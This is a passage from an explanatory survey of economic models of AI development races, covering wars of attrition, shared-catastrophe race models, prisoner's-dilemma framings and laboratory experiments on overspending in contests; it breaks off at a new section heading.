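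A small doubt about the rival's character produces that result. Suppose each developer sees a 1 percent chance that the other will never quit, perhaps because its owner would pay any price to stay in. The longer the fight lasts, the more each believes it faces such an opponent, and eventually an ordinary developer gives up. Because B quits more slowly than A, it would take 46 years to reach that point, compared with 23 for A. In equilibrium the two must reach it at the same time, which is possible only if B sometimes quits at the very start. Under Levin's formula, the probability that B does so is 90 percent, and it rises to 99 percent if the doubt shrinks from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

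Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, likewise finds that small differences in perceived strength have large effects. When the deadline is distant, the side that seems weaker concedes almost at once. Long fights are therefore most plausible between rivals that look evenly matched or disagree about who is stronger. Two developers with equal prizes and a 1 percent doubt about each other would still fight, and ordinary developers would still expect to gain nothing.

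### Learning about a rival by watching it stay

So far, each side has known the other's costs and how much the other values the market. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. Firms with high costs leave earlier, so the longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs. Each firm grows more pessimistic until one leaves. Fudenberg and Tirole also allow for firms with costs so low that they would never leave, which gives the game a single equilibrium. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) adapted their model to the closure of American movie theaters.

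Levin works out a version in which the developers' private information is what winning would be worth to them. Let that value lie anywhere between zero and $200 billion, with every amount equally likely, and let the fight again cost each side $20 billion a year. A developer should stay until another dollar of losses buys only a dollar of expected winnings. If winning is worth v billion dollars to it, it leaves after

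(200 · ln(200/(200 − v)) − v)/20 years

| Value of winning, in $ billion | Leaves after | Average gain from fighting, in $ billion | Average gain from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 years | 6.3 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 25 | 50 |
| 150 | 6.4 years | 56.3 | 75 |
| 180 | 14.0 years | 81 | 90 |

A rival still competing after 1.9 years must value the market at more than $100 billion, and one still competing after 6.4 years must value it at more than $150 billion.

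The fight now has some use, because the developer that would gain more from the market always wins it. The market is worth $133 billion to the winner on average, and the two developers together spend an average of $67 billion on the fight. That leaves them $67 billion, so the fight uses up half the prize instead of all of it. A coin toss would give the market to the developer that values it less half the time, but it would still leave the two with an average of $100 billion between them. The table shows that even a developer with a high value does better with the toss. This result depends on all values being equally likely. If most developers placed a low value on the market, one with a very high value could prefer to fight, since its rival would probably leave soon.

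The table also assumes that both developers follow the same strategy. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that private information alone leaves a continuum of other equilibria, in which one side is more aggressive and the other quits sooner. Economists commonly narrow these down to one by making the winner bear a little of the cost it was prepared to pay, or by adding rivals who never quit. Both methods work only if the prize's possible value has an upper limit. This makes them hard to use for predictions about AI, because people who think advanced AI could transform the economy don't agree on any such limit.

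Myatt adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. A company whose finances are hard to read may therefore have an advantage, because its rival cannot rule out that it is able and willing to hold out for a long time.

### Which firm leaves first

In a shrinking market, being large can be a disadvantage. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, studied firms that differ in size but have the same cost per unit, and that must either keep all their capacity or leave. They reasoned backward from the end of the market, as a made-up example shows.

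A large firm costs $10 billion a year to run and a small one $5 billion. They divide the market's revenue two to one. Revenue is now $15 billion, just enough for both, but will fall by $1 billion every year whichever firms remain. Even alone, the large firm would have to close in five years, when revenue reaches $10 billion. The small firm could then have the market to itself for another five years and make a profit of $12.5 billion. It would first have to lose about $4 billion in total while the two shared the market. The large firm knows that its rival would accept those losses, so it leaves as soon as sharing becomes unprofitable, before either firm loses money.

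Large firms often have lower unit costs, which can reverse the result, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the cost advantage might have to be surprisingly big. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) argues that when firms can reduce capacity bit by bit, large firms cut first and continue until they are the size of their smaller rivals.

Data on 30 chemical products only partly support these predictions. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, found that most firms that left were small and that small plants closed more often. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. Economies of scale and the incentives that Ghemawat and Nalebuff describe both seem to matter.

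Demand for AI is growing, so this model would apply only if a boom ended and left too much capacity. Even then, companies can often shut or rent out part of a data center, so the version with gradual cuts is more relevant. More generally, the survivor need not be the company with the most revenue, because a smaller developer that could survive in a smaller market might be able to wait longer.

Economists disagree about how unpredictable market conditions affect a war of attrition. In *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021) consider two firms whose profits fluctuate and which would receive different amounts if they left the market. In their model, the equilibria with long, costly fights disappear. One firm leaves when market conditions fall below a certain level, and the other never needs to. The firm that leaves is often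 the one that would receive more for leaving.

In *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022), by contrast, unequal firms may still fight, because the weaker one can hope that the market will turn in its favor. The two results appear to differ because of a technical assumption. Décamps and colleagues let a firm randomize whether to quit at isolated levels of market conditions, while Georgiadis and colleagues let it do so only over continuous ranges. Even when unequal firms know everything about each other, the prediction of whether they will fight seems sensitive to such modeling details.

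### Several survivors

A market may have room for more than one firm but not for all of them. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) analyze N + K firms competing for N places, so K must leave. If firms stop paying once they leave, all but one of the surplus firms drop out immediately, starting with those that value a place least. With six developers and three places, two would leave at once and four would keep competing.

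The reason is that a developer gains nothing by waiting if two others must leave before it can win a place. A developer that expects to leave before the last round is certain to lose, so it saves money by leaving now. Waiting a little longer can bring a prize only in the last round, when a single exit will end the fight.

The last round can still be expensive when the market has room for several survivors but there is one developer too many. Assume that four developers remain for three places in the market, and that all of them know each place is worth $60 billion and each developer loses $20 billion a year. A developer wins a place if any of its three rivals quits, so it is indifferent between staying and quitting when the rivals' combined quitting rate is 20/60, or 33 percent a year. Each developer therefore quits at a rate of about 11 percent a year. On average, the fight lasts two and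 a quarter years and costs the four developers $180 billion, the combined value of the three places.

Klemperer and Bulow get a different result when firms that give way must keep paying until the contest is over. This can happen when companies back rival technical standards and all of them suffer until the industry settles on one. When a firm gives way then doesn't depend on how many others must do so or on what they do. Giving way early saves a firm money only if it shortens the contest, so the surplus firms don't rush to leave.

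### How well the model fits AI developers

Part of the model fits the AI industry. A developer can lose money every year and still attract investors who are willing to fund the losses because they hope that rivals will drop out and that the few remaining companies will be very profitable.

A limit on how long investors will fund a developer can prevent a war of attrition if both sides know the limit, but uncertainty about it allows one. If everyone knew that a developer would run out of money in exactly three years, its rival would hold out until then. The developer would be certain to lose, so, as Levin explains, it would do better to leave at the beginning. Raising a large sum may also be useful beyond what the money buys, because it suggests to rivals that waiting will be costly.

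Only costs that a developer can still avoid affect its decision to stay. If contracts oblige it to pay $15 billion of its $20 billion annual cost whether or not it stays, leaving saves it only $5 billion a year. A developer that commits itself in this way may persuade its rival to give up. But if both do it, each will quit at a rate of 2.5 percent a year while the contracts last, instead of 10 percent.

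Other parts of the model fit AI development badly. In its simplest form, all the money spent on fighting is lost, whereas AI developers buy equipment, improve their models and earn revenue from customers. These returns don't necessarily reduce their combined loss. If assets worth $8 billion remained from every $20 billion spent, each developer's net cost of fighting would fall to $12 billion a year. The developers would then fight for more than eight years on average instead of five, and their combined net loss would still average $200 billion.

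Growing revenue makes a bigger difference if it eventually lets both developers earn a profit. Suppose both will break even in three years, and a share of the market will then be worth $50 billion to each. At the start, a developer facing a rival that will never leave would lose $60 billion to gain $50 billion, so it might quit. Six months later, only $50 billion of those losses remain, and from then on it has no reason to leave, whatever its rival does. If neither developer quits in those six months, both survive. Whether AI developers are in a war of attrition therefore depends on whether they could eventually both make money in the same market.

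Technology also changes during the fight. The prize may shrink if cheaper methods let new companies enter, and a company that has fallen behind may catch up. The standard model doesn't allow for catching up, since whoever leaves can't return. The dollar auction does when there are three bidders. Ødegaard and Zheng find equilibria in which the lowest bidder keeps trying to take the lead until the gap becomes too wide, and then the bidding stops. All three can expect to keep some of the prize's value, unlike in the two-bidder contest, where the bidding uses up all of it.

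Society loses less than the developers do, because some of their spending can benefit customers through lower prices. If $12 billion of each developer's $20 billion a year went into selling its services below cost, customers could receive up to $120 billion of the $200 billion spent in an average five-year fight. Settling the fight by coin toss would save the developers this money, but customers would lose the subsidy and face a single seller five years sooner.

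Developers could also wait for each other to stop advancing their technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a dangerous technology, each firm may want the other to stop first. The firm that stops stays in the market and keeps earning profits from the technology it has already built, though it earns less if its rival moves ahead. The main drawback of waiting is a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A developer could therefore be willing both to outspend its rivals for years to stay in business and to stop advancing as soon as it saw them stop.

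## Models of AI races in which all developers share a risk

Developers in an AI race with a shared hazard can lose to a rival, as in a patent race or a war of attrition, but a rival's mistake could also ruin everyone. Economists have modeled such races to find out when the danger would make developers hold back. The answers depend largely on how quickly developers notice that a rival has slowed down, and on whether each expects the others to follow if it stops first.

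*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of this kind. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to one another and how much they know about each other's progress. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues point to the less obvious result that knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead a team to skimp on safety. Each team in the 2016 model chooses only once, so none can respond when another slows down. Fudenberg and Koh remove that restriction in *Racing to Ruin*.

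### When to stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm earns profit continuously, earning more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing the frontier, there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep profiting from the technology they have built.

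In a hypothetical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent a year. The hazard, λ, starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every year. If a firm continues for a short time dt while its rival stands still, its future profits grow by a fraction 0.5 · dt, but it loses all of them with probability λ · dt. Continuing alone therefore raises expected profits until λ reaches the stopping threshold of 50 percent a year, after about 3.3 years.

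If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the threshold. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival no longer gains by continuing alone. Before the threshold, the same reasoning discourages stopping, because the rival would still gain by continuing alone.

Perfect visibility limits the race, but the firms still stop a year later than would be best for them. When both advance, each firm's profits grow at only 25 percent a year, so both would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 25 percent. In the extra year, they run a 30 percent risk of disaster. If they discount future money at 10 percent a year, each ends up about 10 percent worse off than if both had stopped a year earlier, even after counting the extra profits.

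In other versions of the model, the firms may stop before the threshold, though the leader never stops earlier than a monopolist would. When firms compete for market share, the more a technical lead affects their shares, the later the threshold comes.

### Who stops second

A developer may not notice for some time that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the effect of this delay with a race that is already past the threshold. Profits respond to technology as in the example above, but the hazard is now constant at 100 percent a year, which amounts to a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. For every $1 billion a year that a firm currently earns, its future profits are worth, on average:

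- $10 billion if both firms stop now
- $1.18 billion if both race until disaster strikes
- $0.74 billion if it stops and its rival never does

Both firms badly want the race to end, but stopping first benefits a firm only if its rival finds out and stops too. If the rival would take more than 15 years on average to find out, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, and others in which they stop. If the rival would find out sooner, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium.

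Each firm would still rather stop second, because the second to stop ends up with slightly better technology. The result is a war of attrition, though a short one if each firm quickly learns when the other has stopped. A firm that holds out gains only the lead it can build before it learns that its rival has stopped, while every month in which both continue exposes them to the same danger. As the detection delay shrinks, the distance the firms are expected to go past the threshold shrinks at least roughly in proportion.

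### Low, intermediate and high trust

The model so far assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider rivals that might never stop, whatever happens. Trust is then the probability that each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops will probably do so alone. With intermediate trust, two rational firms may stop at the same time, since each is willing to stop if it expects a rational rival to do the same. But neither is willing to stop first, so they may also never stop. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever.

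If a stop takes three years to detect on average, trust in this example is low below 7.5 percent and high above 24 percent. At 50 percent trust, two rational firms have at most a 10 percent chance of racing forever. The two thresholds are this low because the race is so dangerous. Compared with racing forever, a firm loses $0.44 billion if it stops alone and gains $8.8 billion if both stop. In a less dangerous race, firms would need more trust to stop.

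Faster detection can at first eliminate the chance of an early stop. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows this for trust of about 8 percent.

| Average delay in detecting a stop | Stopping together, if the rival is rational | Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped | Stopping first | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
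| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

(Average value to one firm, in $ billion, for every $1 billion of current yearly profit.)

With a three-year delay, stopping at the agreed moment is slightly better than waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so rational firms can stop together. With a one-year delay, waiting is the better choice because proof would arrive sooner, but if both firms wait, neither stops and no proof ever arrives. With a three-month delay, waiting is even more attractive, but a firm that expects its rival to wait does better by stopping first than by racing forever, so one firm can stop and the other can follow. In this example, stopping together fails once the average delay falls below about 28 months, and stopping first isn't worthwhile until it falls below about 7 months, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none.

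All of this assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, a high but constant hazard no longer restrains them, because they bear it whether they stop or not. Their decision then depends on how much each further step adds to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that a higher background risk can prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

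### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, pause and restart. The safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Danger arises only when a firm exceeds the safe level, and it continues during a pause until the safe level catches up. Pacing means that both firms advance exactly as fast as the safe level rises.

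Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 percent, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safe level. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 percent a year, compared with 10 percent if both pace. The model then has three regions:

- If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
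- Between 10 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

The lower boundary is the extra growth that both firms get by racing together. Below it, each firm gains more from racing than from pacing, so racing does not leave the firms worse off. It may still leave the public worse off, because the firms count only their own profits. The upper boundary is the profit growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing to the safe speed. Above it, even a short period of safety is worth the lost growth, including against a rival that never slows down.

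Racing is wasteful in the middle region, where both firms prefer pacing but can get stuck racing. In one of the paper's examples, two evenly matched firms would each get 16 percent more by pacing than by racing. But a firm slightly ahead would lose 1.5 percent by slowing down if its rival kept racing.

Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, because a firm that paces then gives up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5 and 10 percent. However, the speed of safety research is fixed in the model, so firms cannot make pacing more attractive by spending more on that research.

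Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret during this delay and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle region, pacing becomes impossible if the delay is too long. With the growth rates above and an interest rate of 25 percent, the longest delay that allows pacing is about eight months if the hazard is 11 percent a year and about four years if it is 15 percent. In the low-hazard region, pacing fails however short the delay is, and in the high-hazard region it can be sustained however long the delay is.

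Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by giving access to outside evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests AI models. Faster detection never makes pacing harder in this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that is pacing needs a warning that its rival has sped up, and a faster warning deters cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm is waiting for news that its rival has stopped, and faster news makes waiting more rewarding.

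### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and restraint. In the model, three laboratories develop AI during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all three, and more time for safety research makes a catastrophe less likely.

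When laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on research and the period lasts 18 months. It lasts 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximize their joint payoff.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
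| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three laboratories in the model race for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, each laboratory bears only a third of the total loss that its research risks causing, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

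Gan measures their strength by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. (A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−H.) Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because the only cost of waiting is a month's interest. With N racing laboratories, the requirement is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

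where r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, an r of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a π of one half, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. The first term is three times the interest rate because a laboratory that counts only a third of the benefit needs the benefit to be three times as large. The second term comes from the contest.

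The danger has two causes: the contest between laboratories and their failure to count all the hazard from their own research. The share attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. A common rule removes both and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction, but removing the contest second accounts for only 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates responds three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it.

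Racing is Pareto-inefficient among the laboratories. On Gan's figures, the expected value of each laboratory's stake is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as under racing, after discounting for the longer wait. The size of the gain depends on the level of danger. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe under racing, the gain falls to about 19 percent, and the contest's share of the difference in risk falls to 44 percent on average over the two orders.

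Most of the important inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50 percent on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and the 69 months is a result. Gan acknowledges that this choice also partly explains the contest's large role, because the contest has to account for whatever speed the other forces cannot. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the other forces alone would push laboratories past the assumed 50 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these don't assume a race at full speed.

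### Open findings, single pledges and more rivals

If every laboratory immediately publishes its capabilities findings, there is no contest, and Gan shows that the hazard externality also disappears. One laboratory's extra research speeds up all three, so it affects the common arrival date and the common hazard in the same proportion. Each laboratory then weighs the two as the whole industry would, and research falls to the level of the common rule. Delayed or partial publication would restore some of the race, and the model omits foreign rivals that could use the published findings.

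Restraint by a single laboratory reduces the probability of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule binding all three. If one laboratory cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could reduce the danger by making laboratories do more safety work. But if each laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, it would also raise its research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same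 safety effort and a common limit on speed, the probability would be 4 percent. The model doesn't cover how well audits work.

The probability of catastrophe in this race rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption about resources. Each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas in their model, as Gan describes it, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts it toward speed.

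However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can also delay entry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar, older result on investment under uncertainty. In a 2002 paper by Helen Weeds, two rivals both put off a risky investment, like marathon runners who pace one another and delay the sprint.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

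In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks. The country that builds it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

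Against a rival on the slower path, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it brings the cost c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c

If the shared cost c is larger than the advantage of accelerating alone, the countries are in an assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, that advantage is 24. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and an assurance game if c is 30. Despite the report's title, its model allows both games.

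An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the danger is large enough to make it an assurance game. Let W be the gain from winning the race safely, D the loss from a catastrophe and q the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds the AI, nothing changes. Building it while the other side holds back is then worth (1 − q) · W − q · D, which is negative when

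q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q has to be above 50 percent before each side prefers to hold back when the other does. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The formula leaves out the fear of losing the race to a rival, because that fear matters only if the rival is going to build the AI. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who head Anthropic and xAI, have given probabilities of 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have given no number but have said the risk is not zero. In a reply, one reader objects that a person who expects advanced AI to greatly extend their life might value winning much more highly.

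Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that a state may want to stop even if its rival continues. Their model has a leading state and a lagging one. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, while one that pauses to make its AI safe is slower but can still win. They find four possible situations:

- Both states race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
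- Each pauses if it trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance.
- Both pause whatever the other does, because the cost of catastrophe is so high.

Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a moratorium are still limited but becoming more favorable as fear of advanced AI grows. Their third case illustrates that the two sides may have different incentives.

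Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Suppose a developer expects its rival to release a dangerous system tomorrow, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The developer has an 80 percent chance of getting the prize if it releases its own equally dangerous system today, and gets nothing if it waits. The risk of disaster is 20 percent either way, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers go ahead despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. To eliminate it, he proposes making developers privately liable for the harm or having the winner share the prize.

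Much of this disagreement is about whether one side can reduce the danger by holding back alone. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead regardless, in which case restraint achieves nothing. Abraham and colleagues agree that a country should accelerate if it is sure the other will, but they also consider the case where the other might hold back. For Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses reduces the danger even if its rival doesn't, because the pausing state may still win and its AI would be safe. *Racing to Ruin* adds that a rival may respond to what a developer does. If the rival would stop after seeing the developer stop, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out when the developer compares stopping with racing.

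The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company that cares only about its market value can't lose more than that value, even if the disaster kills everyone. Suppose two such companies are worth $500 billion each, the winner of a race gains $2 trillion and the loser becomes worthless, and a catastrophe makes both worthless. By the essay's reasoning, each would race even if the other held back, unless the probability of catastrophe was above 80 percent. Below 60 percent, both would prefer a race to mutual restraint, which makes the game a deadlock. They are in a prisoner's dilemma only between 60 and 80 percent. The essay's case for an assurance game therefore depends on executives caring about more than their shareholders' money, or on governments making them do so.

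None of these works measures the payoffs, so they cannot show which game describes the real race. Abraham and colleagues also simplify by assuming that both countries are alike and see the risks in the same way, and that one of them is certain to succeed. The essay leaves out politics and the difficulty of verifying an agreement.

### The cost of the race itself

Most of these models leave out the cost of racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh state that development has no direct cost, and in *Racing to Ruin* firms likewise give up only safety to advance. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, nobody pays for it, and revenue from customers doesn't affect the laboratories' choices. Abraham and colleagues allow for interim returns on investment but don't model the investment itself. Tan builds on theories in which a firm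 pays a sunk cost to invest, but his result depends on the catastrophe. None of the models includes rivals bidding up researchers' pay or building more data centers than they will need.

Leaving out these costs makes racing look better for the developers than it is. Suppose that each of the two companies worth $500 billion must spend $250 billion on chips, buildings and staff to race. They then prefer a race to mutual restraint only if the probability of catastrophe is below 40 percent, rather than below 60 percent, and the prisoner's dilemma covers the range from 40 to 70 percent. If racing cost each company more than $750 billion, it would leave both worse off on average even with no risk of catastrophe. Yet each would still race if the cost were only somewhat above $750 billion.

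As in a war of attrition, though, costs give developers a reason to hold back only if they can still avoid those costs. How much worse off racing would leave AI developers therefore depends on how much they spend because of their rivals and how much of that spending is already committed.

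## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

An equilibrium describes how much rational players would spend, but real people may spend more or less. Economists test this by having volunteers play the games for small sums of money. In a laboratory, they can set the prize's value and record exactly what each rival spends, which they can rarely do with companies.

### Overspending in contests

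In 1989, Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's contest. Volunteers competed in pairs for $8, changing opponents after every round. In equilibrium each would have spent $2, but on average they spent significantly more. The amounts also varied widely, although all the players were in the same position.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments of this kind. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by 10 to 256 percent. The median excess across the review is 72 percent. In several experiments the average player lost money and would have done better by spending nothing.

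The excess tends to grow with the number of rivals. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, players exceeded the equilibrium by 30 percent in contests of two, 61 percent in contests of four and 230 percent in contests of nine. Applying these figures to Tullock's formula gives the share of the prize that all the players together used up:

| Players | Equilibrium spending, as a share of the prize | Actual spending |
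|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 293% |

People may overspend partly because they make mistakes and have more room to err upward than downward. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Players who had 60 to spend used 29.3 on average, and players who had 40 used 21.0. Someone choosing at random would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one. In the two experiments in the review that found no significant overspending, players also had little money compared with the prize.

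People who overspend also lose fairly little by it. Suppose that in the $100 billion contest one developer spends $50 billion while its rival spends the equilibrium amount of $25 billion. The overspender's average profit falls from $25 billion to $16.7 billion, but the rival's falls from $25 billion to $8.3 billion, so the rival loses twice as much. Luck also makes the mistake harder to notice, because a player who spends too much often wins.

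Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds with real prizes, Sheremeta asked players to bid for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40 percent of them spent money. These players also tended to spend more when the prize was real, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Some of them may have been confused or thought that the experimenter expected a bid.

Others care about doing better than their rivals. Mago and colleagues classified 67 percent of their players as seeking this kind of status. Such a player can see giving up $8.3 billion to cost a rival $16.7 billion as a success. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, lists impulsiveness as another cause of overspending and reports that groups overspend even more than individuals do. This is a reason to doubt that companies avoid the problem simply because many people take part in their decisions.

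Contest theory is better at predicting whether spending will rise or fall than at predicting how much will be wasted. Sheremeta reports that total spending rises with the size of the prize and usually with the number of rivals, and that weaker players cut back when they face a stronger one.

### Underspending in wars of attrition

In the war of attrition, people erred in the opposite direction. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) reports an experiment with 282 volunteers at the University of Mannheim. Two players fought over a prize of 100 points, worth 50 euro cents. Each privately learned their own cost per second of fighting, which was between 2.2 and 4.4 points in the main version. A display then counted the seconds and the mounting cost until one player pressed a button to give up and the other took the prize. Most volunteers played 24 rounds and changed partners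 every six.

Players with higher costs gave up sooner, as the theory predicts. But in the main version, players were willing to hold out for about 18 percent less time than in equilibrium, and they paid about 21 percent less in total. The results were similar when players changed partners every round, so repeated dealings with the same partner don't seem to be the reason.

The gap narrowed when players had to fix their limits in advance instead of watching the clock. Their limits were about 8 percent below equilibrium, a difference that could be due to chance, and payments were 11 percent below. In an all-pay auction with the same prize and costs, bids were about 13 percent above equilibrium, which could also be due to chance.

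Hörisch and Kirchkamp expected overspending because most earlier experiments with contests and all-pay auctions had found it. They do not settle what caused the difference. Dislike of risk would make people give up sooner in a war of attrition, but according to their formulas, it should also have lowered total payments in the all-pay auction, where payments were close to equilibrium. People may also find it easier to stop when they can see their losses growing.

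The median excess of 72 percent overstates the conflict with the contest experiments, because it includes contests with many players. From the 30 experiments, Sheremeta estimates an excess of only about 22 percent when two players compete once and each has a budget equal to the value of the prize.

Waste can remain high even when players fight less. With the costs in the main version, equilibrium play would use up about 81 percent of the prize, so a reduction of about a fifth still leaves the two players spending nearly two thirds of it.

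Experiments also support Levin's doubts about the equilibrium in which the side with more to gain loses more often. Sheremeta reports that when one side has an advantage, it tends to win.

### Leaders and followers in patent races

In a patent race with several stages, rivals can see who is ahead and adjust. In a 1987 model by Harris and Vickers, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race comes to resemble a monopoly as the gap widens. This would limit duplication, since the follower would soon stop paying for research that the leader was likely to finish first.

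Zizzo (2002) tested the model in *Racing with uncertainty* and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and wider gaps did not turn the race into something like a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, as the model predicted. But investment tended to rise with progress in general, which the model doesn't explain.

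The results of a newer experiment are closer to the theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players tried hardest when they were level, somewhat less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Players also invested more after benefiting from a rival's research in the previous round. The two experiments differ on how readily followers cut back. If close followers keep investing, as they did in Zizzo's experiment, both rivals may go on paying for the same work until late in the race.

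### Safe and unsafe moves in an AI race

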